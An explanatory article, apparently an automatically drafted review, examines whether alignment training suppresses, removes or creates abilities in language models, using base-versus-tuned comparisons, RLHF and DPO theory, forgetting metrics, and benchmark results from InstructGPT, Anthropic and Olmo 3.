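# Does alignment training suppress what language models can do? Evidence from comparing base and preference-tuned models

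## What are base and preference-tuned models, and what would it mean for tuning to suppress an ability?

A language model is a program that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. Developers often publish a model in two versions. The *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. The *tuned model*, usually labelled "chat" or "instruct", is the base model after post-training, which is further training on example answers, on judgments about which answers are better, and more recently on problems with checkable solutions.

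The base and tuned versions of a model differ in their benchmark scores, how much confidence they express, how much they vary their wording, which requests they refuse and how they describe themselves. Where the base model does better, a common explanation is that tuning has hidden an ability that is still in the network. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, and choosing between them requires knowing something about what each stage of training does.

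### From next-token training to a chatbot

The first stage of training, pretraining, typically runs over 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code, according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Nothing in this text marks a question as something to answer. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model might continue with "Canberra", but quiz sheets contain that question too, so it might equally continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", or with "Sydney", a mistake that people often write down. In an example from Lambert, two models were given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, named George W. Bush. The base model went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona,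 while the tuned model gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers pair prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on these pairs, counting errors only on the answer's tokens. One pair might be the Australia question and the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." After training on enough pairs, the network answers the question instead of continuing the quiz. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 instruction examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

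Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers to imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The SFT model writes two answers to a prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of answer a beating answer b equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to produce higher-scoring answers. If both answers to the Australia question name Canberra and the labeller prefers the one that explains why it isn't Sydney, the comparison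 teaches style but no geography.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β·log[p(a)/p₀(a)] − β·log[p(b)/p₀(b)] )

where a is the preferred answer, b the rejected one, p the model in training, p₀ a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β a constant. Lowering the loss raises a relative to b, each measured against its starting probability. The preferences need not be human. For the "thinking" version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took the preferred answers from a fairly strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from its much weaker 0.6B sibling.

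The newest common stage uses no preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker compares the output with a known solution, or runs the code, and rewards the model only when it succeeds. For the Australia question, the checker could be a few lines of code that look for "Canberra". The boundary with preference tuning is blurry in practice, since Olmo 3's last stage mixes such checks with scores from another language model acting as judge.

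### What the RLHF objective rewards

The best theoretical reason to expect tuning to rearrange abilities, without adding or deleting any, comes from the objective behind RLHF. Training seeks the model p that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

for prompts x and answers y sampled from p. The first term is the expected reward. The KL divergence is the average of log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x) over those answers: zero if the model has not moved from its starting point p₀, larger the further it moves. β sets the price of moving. The optimum has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO:

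q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The paper also notes that without the KL term, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, an extreme form of the narrowing that tuned models show. The same formula applies to RLVR, with only the source of the reward changed (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

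Suppose the starting model answers the Australia question with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 60% and "I'm not sure" 10%. If β is 0.25 and one favoured answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the favoured answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(4), about 54.6.

| Answer | Starting model | Optimum if "Canberra" earns the reward | Optimum if "I'm not sure" earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
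| "Canberra" | 30% | 95.9% | 4.7% |
| "Sydney" | 60% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| "I'm not sure" | 10% | 0.6% | 85.8% |

Neither reward produces a new answer. Rewarding "Canberra" makes a model that was usually wrong usually right by favoring an answer it already gave, though the reward did add information about which answer to favor. Rewarding "I'm not sure" reduces the correct answer to about one response in twenty, but the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are still one to two. This is the purest form of suppression, because the correct answer becomes rare while the model keeps everything it had to distinguish that answer from the alternatives.

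*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best answers among those the starting model supports. But a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so limiting the optimum to supported answers rules out very little. Suppose the starting model would write a correct proof once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 and β at 0.1, the optimum writes it about 2% of the time; with β at 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. Most people would call that a new ability, even though the starting model already gave the proof some probability.

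### Why real training departs from the optimum

The reward may set a target that does not capture what people prefer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this failure from failure to approximate the target, and add that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights.

Sampling also limits what reinforcement learning can teach, because it can only reward answers that the model writes during training, and no one samples a million attempts per prompt. Ettinger and colleagues remove any group of sampled answers that all received the same reward, because such a group gives no gradient. The model therefore learns nothing directly from a problem it fails on every sampled attempt, even if the optimal model would solve it.

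Many developers now leave out the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and say that it allows less restricted updates without destabilising training. The omission matters less if *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is right that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Still, the optimum above assumes the penalty, so it does not formally apply to a run without one.

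For the question of lost knowledge, the most important departure from the formula is that the network uses one set of weights for all prompts, while the formula treats each prompt separately. An update that improves answers about capitals can therefore disturb answers about something else. Laubrock (2026) reports an example from supervised training in *Represented but misread*. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news to the fine-tuning data made a model better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its judgments on chat messages.

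The reweighting argument doesn't apply to the step from the base model to the SFT model, because the reference p₀ in RLHF is normally the SFT model. For the 7B thinking model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million SFT examples, with much of the reasoning written by other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training on such text can add methods and facts that the base model never had.

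### Ability and default behaviour

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the need for preference tuning with a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should be aware of the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. In their view, tuning is meant to select desired behaviour from a model's wide stock of knowledge. A tuned model that never names Sydney when asked for Australia's capital may still be able to write a character who thinks Sydney is the capital.

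Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) build the *CapTrack* test suite on this distinction. They measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default (such as how readily and at what length it answers), and how reliably it follows instructions such as a required output format. One model that they trained further on legal data changed in ways that a single accuracy figure would have missed. Its score on a standard knowledge test barely moved (+0.4%), but it lost 16.4% on robustness across languages, which they count as competence, and 4.3% on their verbosity measure, which they count as default behaviour.

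*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, sampling or a small amount of training. Lambert holds an elicitation theory of post-training: "Base models determine the ceiling. Post-training's job has been to reach it." He leaves open whether very large reinforcement learning runs still fit that description. Comparisons between base and tuned models can easily mislead, because a tuned model has a recognisable default, whereas a base model's behaviour depends heavily on the document it seems to be continuing. Setting a carefully prompted base model against a tuned model's first reply compares what the base model can do with what the tuned model does by default.

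### Four explanations of a gap

A *suppressed ability* is one that the base model shows and the tuned model does not show by default, but that a small change restores in the tuned model without supplying any answers. Suppose someone pastes in unsigned letters and asks where each writer grew up. The base model, continuing "The writer grew up in", usually names the right region from the spelling. The tuned model replies that it cannot tell, but when asked for a best guess, it does as well as the base model. That request contained no information about the regions, so the tuned model already had the ability.

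A *format difference* is a gap in scores that disappears once both models get suitable prompts, comparable sampling, and answer extraction and grading that work for both. For example, a quiz program that accepts only the single word "Canberra" will mark "It's Canberra, though many people say Sydney" as wrong, even though the answer is correct. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparisons come from models failing to follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. This probably happened on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scores 34.2 and the 7B version scores 54.4, since a model ten times larger is unlikely to be worse at reading.

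A *lost ability* is one that the base model has and that no light change restores in the tuned model. Suppose a base model writes decent recipes in Faroese, but its tuned version, after training on conversations almost entirely in English, garbles the grammar however one phrases the request. Further training on Faroese text might fix this, but only by teaching the model the language again. Loss is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence for it is that attempts to restore the ability have failed, and an untried prompt could still work.

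Tuning can also *create an ability*, one that the tuned model has and that no elicitation brings out of the base model. For example, a chatbot can learn its name through tuning. Ettinger and colleagues put 290 identity prompts into their SFT data, and no prompt could extract the name from a base model trained before anyone had chosen it. Other cases are harder to classify. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements containing a negation. Simple classifiers could identify the truth almost perfectly from the internal states of every model, including the base models, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. Whether this counts as creation or elicitation depends on whether a better prompt would have got the same answers out of the base model.

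One gap can mix several of these, and telling them apart takes controlled comparisons in which only one thing changes at a time.

### Most published pairs measure all of post-training

A comparison between a base model and its chat version measures the combined effect of every training stage, but researchers often credit the result to RLHF. Where they have checkpoints from each stage, most of the change frequently occurs during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on a recall task and found 194 failures out of 400 for the base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. It cautions that even these stage-by-stage comparisons do not isolate the effect of a training objective. In both models for which Laubrock had checkpoints by stage, the change in authorship judgments also arose during SFT. The 8B version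 of Tülu 3 had its best safety score, 93.1, after SFT, and DPO lowered it to 87.2.

Papers also use these labels differently. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint in each of seven model lineages, but "aligned" means DPO in four of them and not always in the other three. A "base" model may now have been trained on instructions. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base training. Thede and colleagues, who find that SFT causes more drift than DPO, start from models that others had already post-trained.

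To attribute a lost ability to preference tuning specifically, one must compare the tuned model with at least the SFT checkpoint it started from, and preferably also with a control trained on the same material. Ettinger and colleagues ran such a control, starting from an SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with a weak model's rejected ones, raised it to 72.9.

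## How can a paired comparison separate suppression from formatting and lost knowledge?

Suppose a base model answers 80% of a quiz correctly and its tuned version answers 60%. To find out why, a researcher first removes every difference between the two tests except the training. If a gap remains, they look for the training stage where it appeared, list the questions that went from right to wrong, and try to get the tuned model to answer them correctly.

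### Matching the pair and the prompts

The tuned model must descend from the base model it is compared with, and names are a poor guide to lineage. Olmo 3's instruct version starts SFT from the thinking version's SFT checkpoint, although the names suggest that both branch directly from the base, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with the base therefore also measures the effect of about 2.3 million reasoning examples.

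Prompt format is harder to equalise. Tuned models normally take prompts in a chat template, which marks the system, user and assistant turns with special tokens, while base models take ordinary text. Testing each model in its own format therefore changes the format and the weights together. A two-by-two design fixes this by testing both models in both formats. The invented scores below show three situations in which the base model scores 80 in plain text and the tuned model scores 60 in the template, so testing each model only in its own format would not distinguish them.

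| Cause of the gap | Base, plain text | Base, chat template | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template lowers any model's score | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| The tuned weights do worse in any format | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuning attached a new default to the template | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The top row shows a format difference. The bottom row shows suppression, because removing the template restores the tuned model's answers and the template doesn't harm the base model. The middle row could be suppression or lost knowledge, and only trying to recover the answers can help distinguish the two.

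Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, applied this design to 120 pairs of models, using them to predict people's choices in bargaining and other repeated games. With each model in its own format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template. They conclude that the base models' advantage lies in the weights, which seems right, but the ratio fell by almost half, so format may have contributed to the original result. It is hard to say how much, because a count of wins doesn't measure the size of a gap and the set of usable comparisons can change with the format.

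A pair was usable only if both models put an average of at least 80% of their probability on the permitted answers. This filter keeps confusion about the format from counting as bad prediction. It also limits the result to prompts that both models could handle. Two of the alternative wordings that Shapira and colleagues tried failed almost completely for base models.

Identical prompts can be unfair too. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave chat-style prompts without examples to Qwen's coding models, which are base models with extra training on code. Asked about a US president, such a model might respond and then continue into code, with the answer somewhere in the output. This looked like heavy forgetting, but much of the apparent forgetting went away when the prompt included worked examples. The main experiments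 therefore give base models a few worked examples and tuned models an instruction in their own template. Both kinds of comparison are useful, because identical prompts isolate the effect of the weights and prompts suited to each model show what it can do.

Worked examples in the prompt bias tests of a model's default behaviour. A few truthful answers would push a base model towards truthfulness, so Harmon and colleagues run their safety tests only between pairs of instruction-tuned models.

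### Sampling, grading and checkpoints

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. Matching the settings rules out temperature as the cause of a gap but runs the base model outside its normal range, so results at the recommended settings are worth reporting too. Shapira and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the probabilities of the permitted answers directly instead of sampling.

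A grading program can by itself produce a large score gap that can be mistaken for lost knowledge. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained small test models on instruction data with and without the special chat tokens. Including the tokens cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The models trained with the special tokens kept printing them in their answers, and Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the program that reads the answers.

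Harmon and colleagues found milder cases. Some coding models assigned the right answer to a variable and then printed the variable. Others, when the options were numbers, gave the number when the grader required the letter. In the later conference version of the paper, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) used another language model to extract the answers. The overall pattern stayed the same, but one maths model that had seemed to forget far more than the rest now had results closer to theirs. The extracting model was also given the correct answer, which could make it lenient, so someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand for both models being compared.

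If a gap remains after all this, checkpoints from each training stage can show where it arose, but few developers publish them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released thousands of checkpoints for OLMo 2, along with the data for its post-training stages. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of its successor, Olmo 3, which let Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 versions of the 7B model. Six of these came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, which separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the SFT that normally precedes it.

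Training stages can also have opposite effects. Thede and colleagues found that preference optimisation can partly recover capabilities lost earlier. Comparing only the base and final models shows the net effect, so researchers could blame preference tuning for damage that it had partly repaired.

### Scoring item by item

Average scores, like end-to-end comparisons, can hide changes that cancel out. A tuned model that forgets 100 facts and learns 100 others has the same average as before. Harmon and colleagues therefore score every question before and after training. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after. Backward transfer, BT, is the share it got wrong before and right after.

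If accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 75%, the net loss is 50 correct answers. But a question-by-question comparison might show that the tuned model missed 120 questions the base model got right (F = 12%) and got right 70 that the base model missed (BT = 7%).

Some of these flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, every three wrong guesses should come with one lucky hit, so the base model's 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones. The tuned model gets 25% of all questions wrong, so about 17 of those 67 should turn into errors by chance. As a formula, with accuracies written as fractions:

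F(chance) = [(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

Here that is (0.20/3) × 0.25, or 1.7 percentage points. The chance term for backward transfer is the same because it multiplies the same quantities. Subtracting 1.7 points from each raw rate leaves forgetting of about 10.3% and backward transfer of about 5.3%. About 67 of the base model's 800 correct answers were lucky guesses, so it could have forgotten only the other 733. The corrected loss of 103 answers is 14% of those.

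The paper's example contains an error. It describes a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, and it gives the corrected figure as "only about 6%". Under the formula, chance accounts for 2 of the 10 points, so the corrected figure should be 8%. The error appears in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version.

The guessing assumptions matter more than the slip. Models don't always guess evenly among the four options. A model that can rule out two of them will guess right half the time, which produces more lucky hits than the formula predicts. If a model always picks Sydney as the capital of Australia, it isn't guessing and will be wrong on every run, which produces fewer lucky hits than predicted.

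The formula also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, and it applies the tuned model's overall error rate to the base model's lucky guesses. But a question that one model has to guess is probably hard for the other as well. Suppose we compare the base model with itself, and it reliably answers 733 of the 1,000 questions and guesses the other 267, scoring about 800 on each run. The probability that a guessed question is right on the first run and wrong on the second is 1/4 × 3/4, so this happens on about 50 questions. The formula accounts for only 13 of them, so even after the correction, the model would appear to have lost knowledge of 3.7% of the test when it had lost none.

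A paired comparison should therefore include a second run of the base model. This run measures how many answers flip without alignment training, including flips from random sampling, which the formula leaves out. If the second run gets 50 questions wrong that the first run got right, only about 70 of the tuned model's 120 losses need another explanation.

Harmon and colleagues partly do this in the conference version. They run every test at least three times and compare their measure with a stricter one, which counts a question as forgotten only if the base model gets it right on two runs and the tuned model gets it wrong on two. If both models are guessing among four options, the stricter measure counts a question as forgotten about 3.5% of the time, compared with 19% for single runs. The two measures correlate strongly across tests, which is good evidence that their measure ranks tests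 correctly but doesn't show that it gives the right amount of forgetting.

### Trying to restore the missing answers

Once researchers have identified questions that the base model reliably gets right and the tuned model reliably misses, they still need to test whether anything lets the tuned model answer them correctly. These recovery tests differ in how much information they add. The more a test adds, the less its success reveals about what the tuned model already had, so it makes sense to begin with the test that adds least.

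With a **bare prompt**, the researcher drops the chat template, asks for a best guess, or has the model complete a sentence, without supplying the answer. Information can still leak in if the researcher keeps rewording the prompt until the right answer appears. For example, repeatedly replying "try again" to a four-option question will eventually produce the right answer by elimination. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of questions and testing it on another.

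Few-shot examples are worked questions and answers placed before the real question. They show the model what the task is, what an answer should look like and that it should give one. They can also teach the content, especially if all the questions follow one rule that the model could learn from the examples. Harmon and colleagues suggest studying examples that show the format without supplying relevant knowledge. For instance, if examples about rivers restore a model's answers to chemistry questions, the examples can't have supplied the chemistry knowledge.

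A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the tuned network's internal activations as it processes a question. This leaves the network unchanged, but the probe learns from labelled answers, perhaps thousands of them, and may work out something that the network never did. Training the same probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline for how much it can learn by itself. Even a clean success supports a weaker conclusion than a restored answer would. It can show that knowledge survived tuning but not that the ability to answer did, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use, as some of Laubrock's base models did with negated statements.

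**Brief retraining** with a small amount of fine-tuning can recover abilities that no prompt reaches, but it can also teach them afresh. The answers to the test questions must therefore not appear in the training examples. A second control is to give the same examples to a similar model that never had the ability. If 200 sentences of Faroese make the tuned model fluent again but the other model still can't use the language, the tuned model had kept most of its Faroese.

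The size of the weight change gives a rough check on whether fine-tuning was brief enough to test recovery. Harmon and colleagues measured this change relative to the size of the original weights and found 0.6% for s1.1, a model fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning examples, about 20% for the heavily trained OpenThinker3, and 87% for Qwen's 7B coding model. Fine-tuning that changes the weights about as little as s1.1's did could plausibly test recovery, but after a change of 87% it would be hard to say that the original model had recovered anything.

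The SFT stage of Olmo 3's thinking version greatly reduced the variety of the model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that the instruct version's SFT stage, which starts from that checkpoint, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. But this stage used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, so the result can't show how much of the regained variety had survived in the weights and how much came from the new examples. They also tried a lighter intervention, making the thinking model answer without reasoning first, which brought back essentially none of the lost variety.

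Researchers should run each of these tests on the base model too. If few-shot examples raise the tuned model from 60% to 75% and the base model from 80% to 95%, both models have improved, but the gap between them is still 20 points.

### Why failure proves less than success

A single clean recovery shows that the ability survived, but a failed one doesn't show that it was lost, because an untried prompt might still work. Harmon and colleagues likewise warn that the corrected forgetting they measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still in the model.

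Failed tests are some evidence that an ability was lost, and they are stronger evidence when the tests are better at restoring suppressed abilities. Suppose suppression and loss seem equally likely at the start, and the full set of tests would restore 80% of suppressed abilities. If every test fails, the probability of loss rises from 50% to 83%. If the tests would restore only 30% of suppressed abilities, the same result raises it to 59%.

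Researchers could estimate that detection rate by training copies of a model to withhold abilities the model is known to have, and counting how many the tests recover. The estimate would probably be too high, because a behaviour someone has just trained in on purpose may be easier to undo than the side effects of training on millions of ordinary examples.

The same caution applies to claims that tuning created an ability, because base models are hard to prompt and may not show abilities they already have. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer they see to better instruction following. If they are right, that part of the transfer comes from eliciting old knowledge rather than from new learning.

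### Base models that have already seen instructions

Recent base models have already had some training in answering questions, although a paired comparison treats them as if they had none. Olmo 3's base training included instruction data and reasoning traces, in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage that followed the main pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues generated some of those traces with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Both are tuned models, so the Olmo 3 base model has already learned from the output of post-trained models.

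In a test on an earlier version of the mixture, with the number of tokens held constant, including the instruction data and reasoning traces raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. If this base model reasons nearly as well as its tuned version, a researcher therefore can't conclude that it learned to do so from ordinary web text. Refusals or assistant-like phrases in a base model's output may also come from data of this kind.

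Instruction collections can also contain benchmark tests. Ettinger and colleagues found whole benchmark splits in some of their sources and removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, the reading comprehension test, from collections such as Flan. A base model trained without this filtering could start with an inflated score. A drop after tuning would then look like a lost ability, even though the original score partly reflected memorised answers.

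Some releases avoid the problem. The US developer Arcee AI saved *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* after training it on 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before annealing, the late phase in which developers lower the learning rate. The model has 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active per token. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, which TrueBase skips. But "no instruction data" presumably refers to what Arcee chose to add, so the web text could still include chatbot conversations that people have posted online.

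The same training run produced Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, saved after 17 trillion tokens, and a lightly post-trained chat model called Preview. Differences between Base and TrueBase, an earlier checkpoint, can't be attributed to instruction data alone, because Base also had 7 trillion more tokens, the annealing phase and training on longer documents. An early checkpoint may also have seen instruction data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a smaller model with 26 billion parameters, also predates annealing, but Arcee AI doesn't describe it as free of instruction data.

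### Who can run the comparison

A paired comparison needs a base checkpoint, so outsiders can run one only on models whose base versions are public. Shapira and colleagues tested pairs from Google's Gemma family, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, so all four developers have released base models. But a developer may release some base models and withhold others. For example, Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues use as a main point of comparison for Olmo 3, has no public base version.

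It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives any outside researcher a base checkpoint for the strongest closed models of late 2026. The models they sell to the public are tuned. Outsiders can look for hidden abilities in these models by changing the prompt, but they can't check whether the base model had those abilities. The evidence on suppression therefore comes mostly from open models, many of them small, and it may not carry over to systems with much longer and more elaborate post-training.

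## Do tuned models score higher or lower than their base models on benchmarks?

Tuned models often score higher than their base models on some benchmarks and lower on others. They usually do better on mathematics and logic, and on tests without worked examples in the prompt. They have done worse on tasks including reading comprehension and translation. When alignment training lowers performance on other tasks, researchers call the loss an *alignment tax*.

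### InstructGPT's losses

Much of the early evidence concerns InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) compares four kinds of model at three sizes: GPT-3, an SFT model, a model trained with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and InstructGPT, also called "PPO-ptx", which mixes the RLHF updates with next-token training on pretraining text.

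Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the model scored lower than GPT-3 on several benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, and their F1 score measures word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU similarly measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage.

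| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1), no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (F1), no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English (BLEU), no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
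| HellaSwag (% correct), no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, adding pretraining text to PPO training undid roughly 80% of PPO's loss on SQuADv2 and 70% of its loss on translation, but only 15% on DROP. The remaining DROP gap looks mostly like a format difference, because InstructGPT trails GPT-3 by 12 points without worked examples but only 2 with them. DROP is scored by F1, which penalises extra words. For one question with the reference answer "25 to 44", the reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would score only about 40%. Worked examples show the model that a short answer is enough.

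Few-shot examples helped the plain PPO model much less, and it still trailed GPT-3 by about 7 points on DROP, 18 on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The model may have lost some ability at these tasks, or the ability may have been suppressed in a way that a few examples could not reverse. The success of PPO-ptx doesn't show which, because that model also trained on pretraining text during RLHF, which may have prevented the damage instead of undoing it.

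The prompt also affects which training stage seems responsible for the DROP loss. Most of the loss is already present in the SFT model when the prompt contains no examples, but with examples the SFT model scores slightly higher than GPT-3 and the loss appears only in the PPO model. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores is also only a rough estimate of RLHF's effect, because the PPO runs started from supervised models trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and these may not be the SFT models in the table.

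Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, to as much as 100 times the default on their 1.3B model. Reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover. This is likely because the penalty only measures how far the model has moved on its training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It does little to protect behaviour on text unlike those prompts, whereas pretraining text is much more varied.

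The customers' prompts also help explain how labellers could prefer a model that did worse on benchmarks. Only about 18% of them involved classification or question answering, while about 57% involved open-ended writing or brainstorming.

### Anthropic's larger models gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported a much more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Before applying RLHF, Anthropic skipped the usual SFT stage and used only context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt came before the conversation. The paper's comparison therefore comes closer than most to isolating the effect of preference tuning.

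*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science questions and text completion. Small models scored lower after tuning, a decline the paper describes as severe "alignment taxes". The tuned 13B and 52B models scored higher than their base versions without worked examples in the prompt, and equally well with them. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), reported a similar result: modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models.

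Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175B PPO model scored lower than its base model despite being more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model. The two groups' results also differ on HellaSwag, where PPO by itself lowered OpenAI's score but Anthropic's larger models improved. The groups used different base models, preference data and training procedures, any of which could be responsible.

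The equal scores with worked examples suggest that RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use. It seems to provide some of the help that a base model gets from examples. If RLHF had taught the larger models much new knowledge, the tuned versions should have kept their lead when both versions were given examples.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also compared a model's scores on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. The average barely changed, but scores rose noticeably on some exams and fell noticeably on others.

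### What newer models gain and forget

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of a starting model and a training method on 12 benchmarks, split into nearly 100 subjects. The table shows some of their results for models tuned from a base model. Each cell gives the percentage of questions forgotten, then the percentage gained, both corrected for guessing. QwQ is a reasoning model, and the other four are ordinary instruct models.

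| Tuned model | All | Maths | Logic | Science and technology | "Culture" | "Knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 / 10.5 | 7.7 / 18.9 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 6.5 / 11.4 | 11.7 / 7.9 | 6.8 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 / 11.0 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 7.3 / 19.3 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 5.9 / 15.1 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
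| QwQ 32B | 5.4 / 10.3 | 1.5 / 22.5 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 2.2 / 13.8 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 |

All five tuned models gained more correct answers than they lost, but the net change can be tiny. Llama's average score rose by only 0.6 points, while over 10% of its answers changed from wrong to right and over 10% from right to wrong.

Some of these changes are noise. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that started from QwQ, gives a rough estimate of how much. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its extra training hardly changed it, yet it forgot 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. The noise is probably greater for the weaker models in the table, which guess more often.

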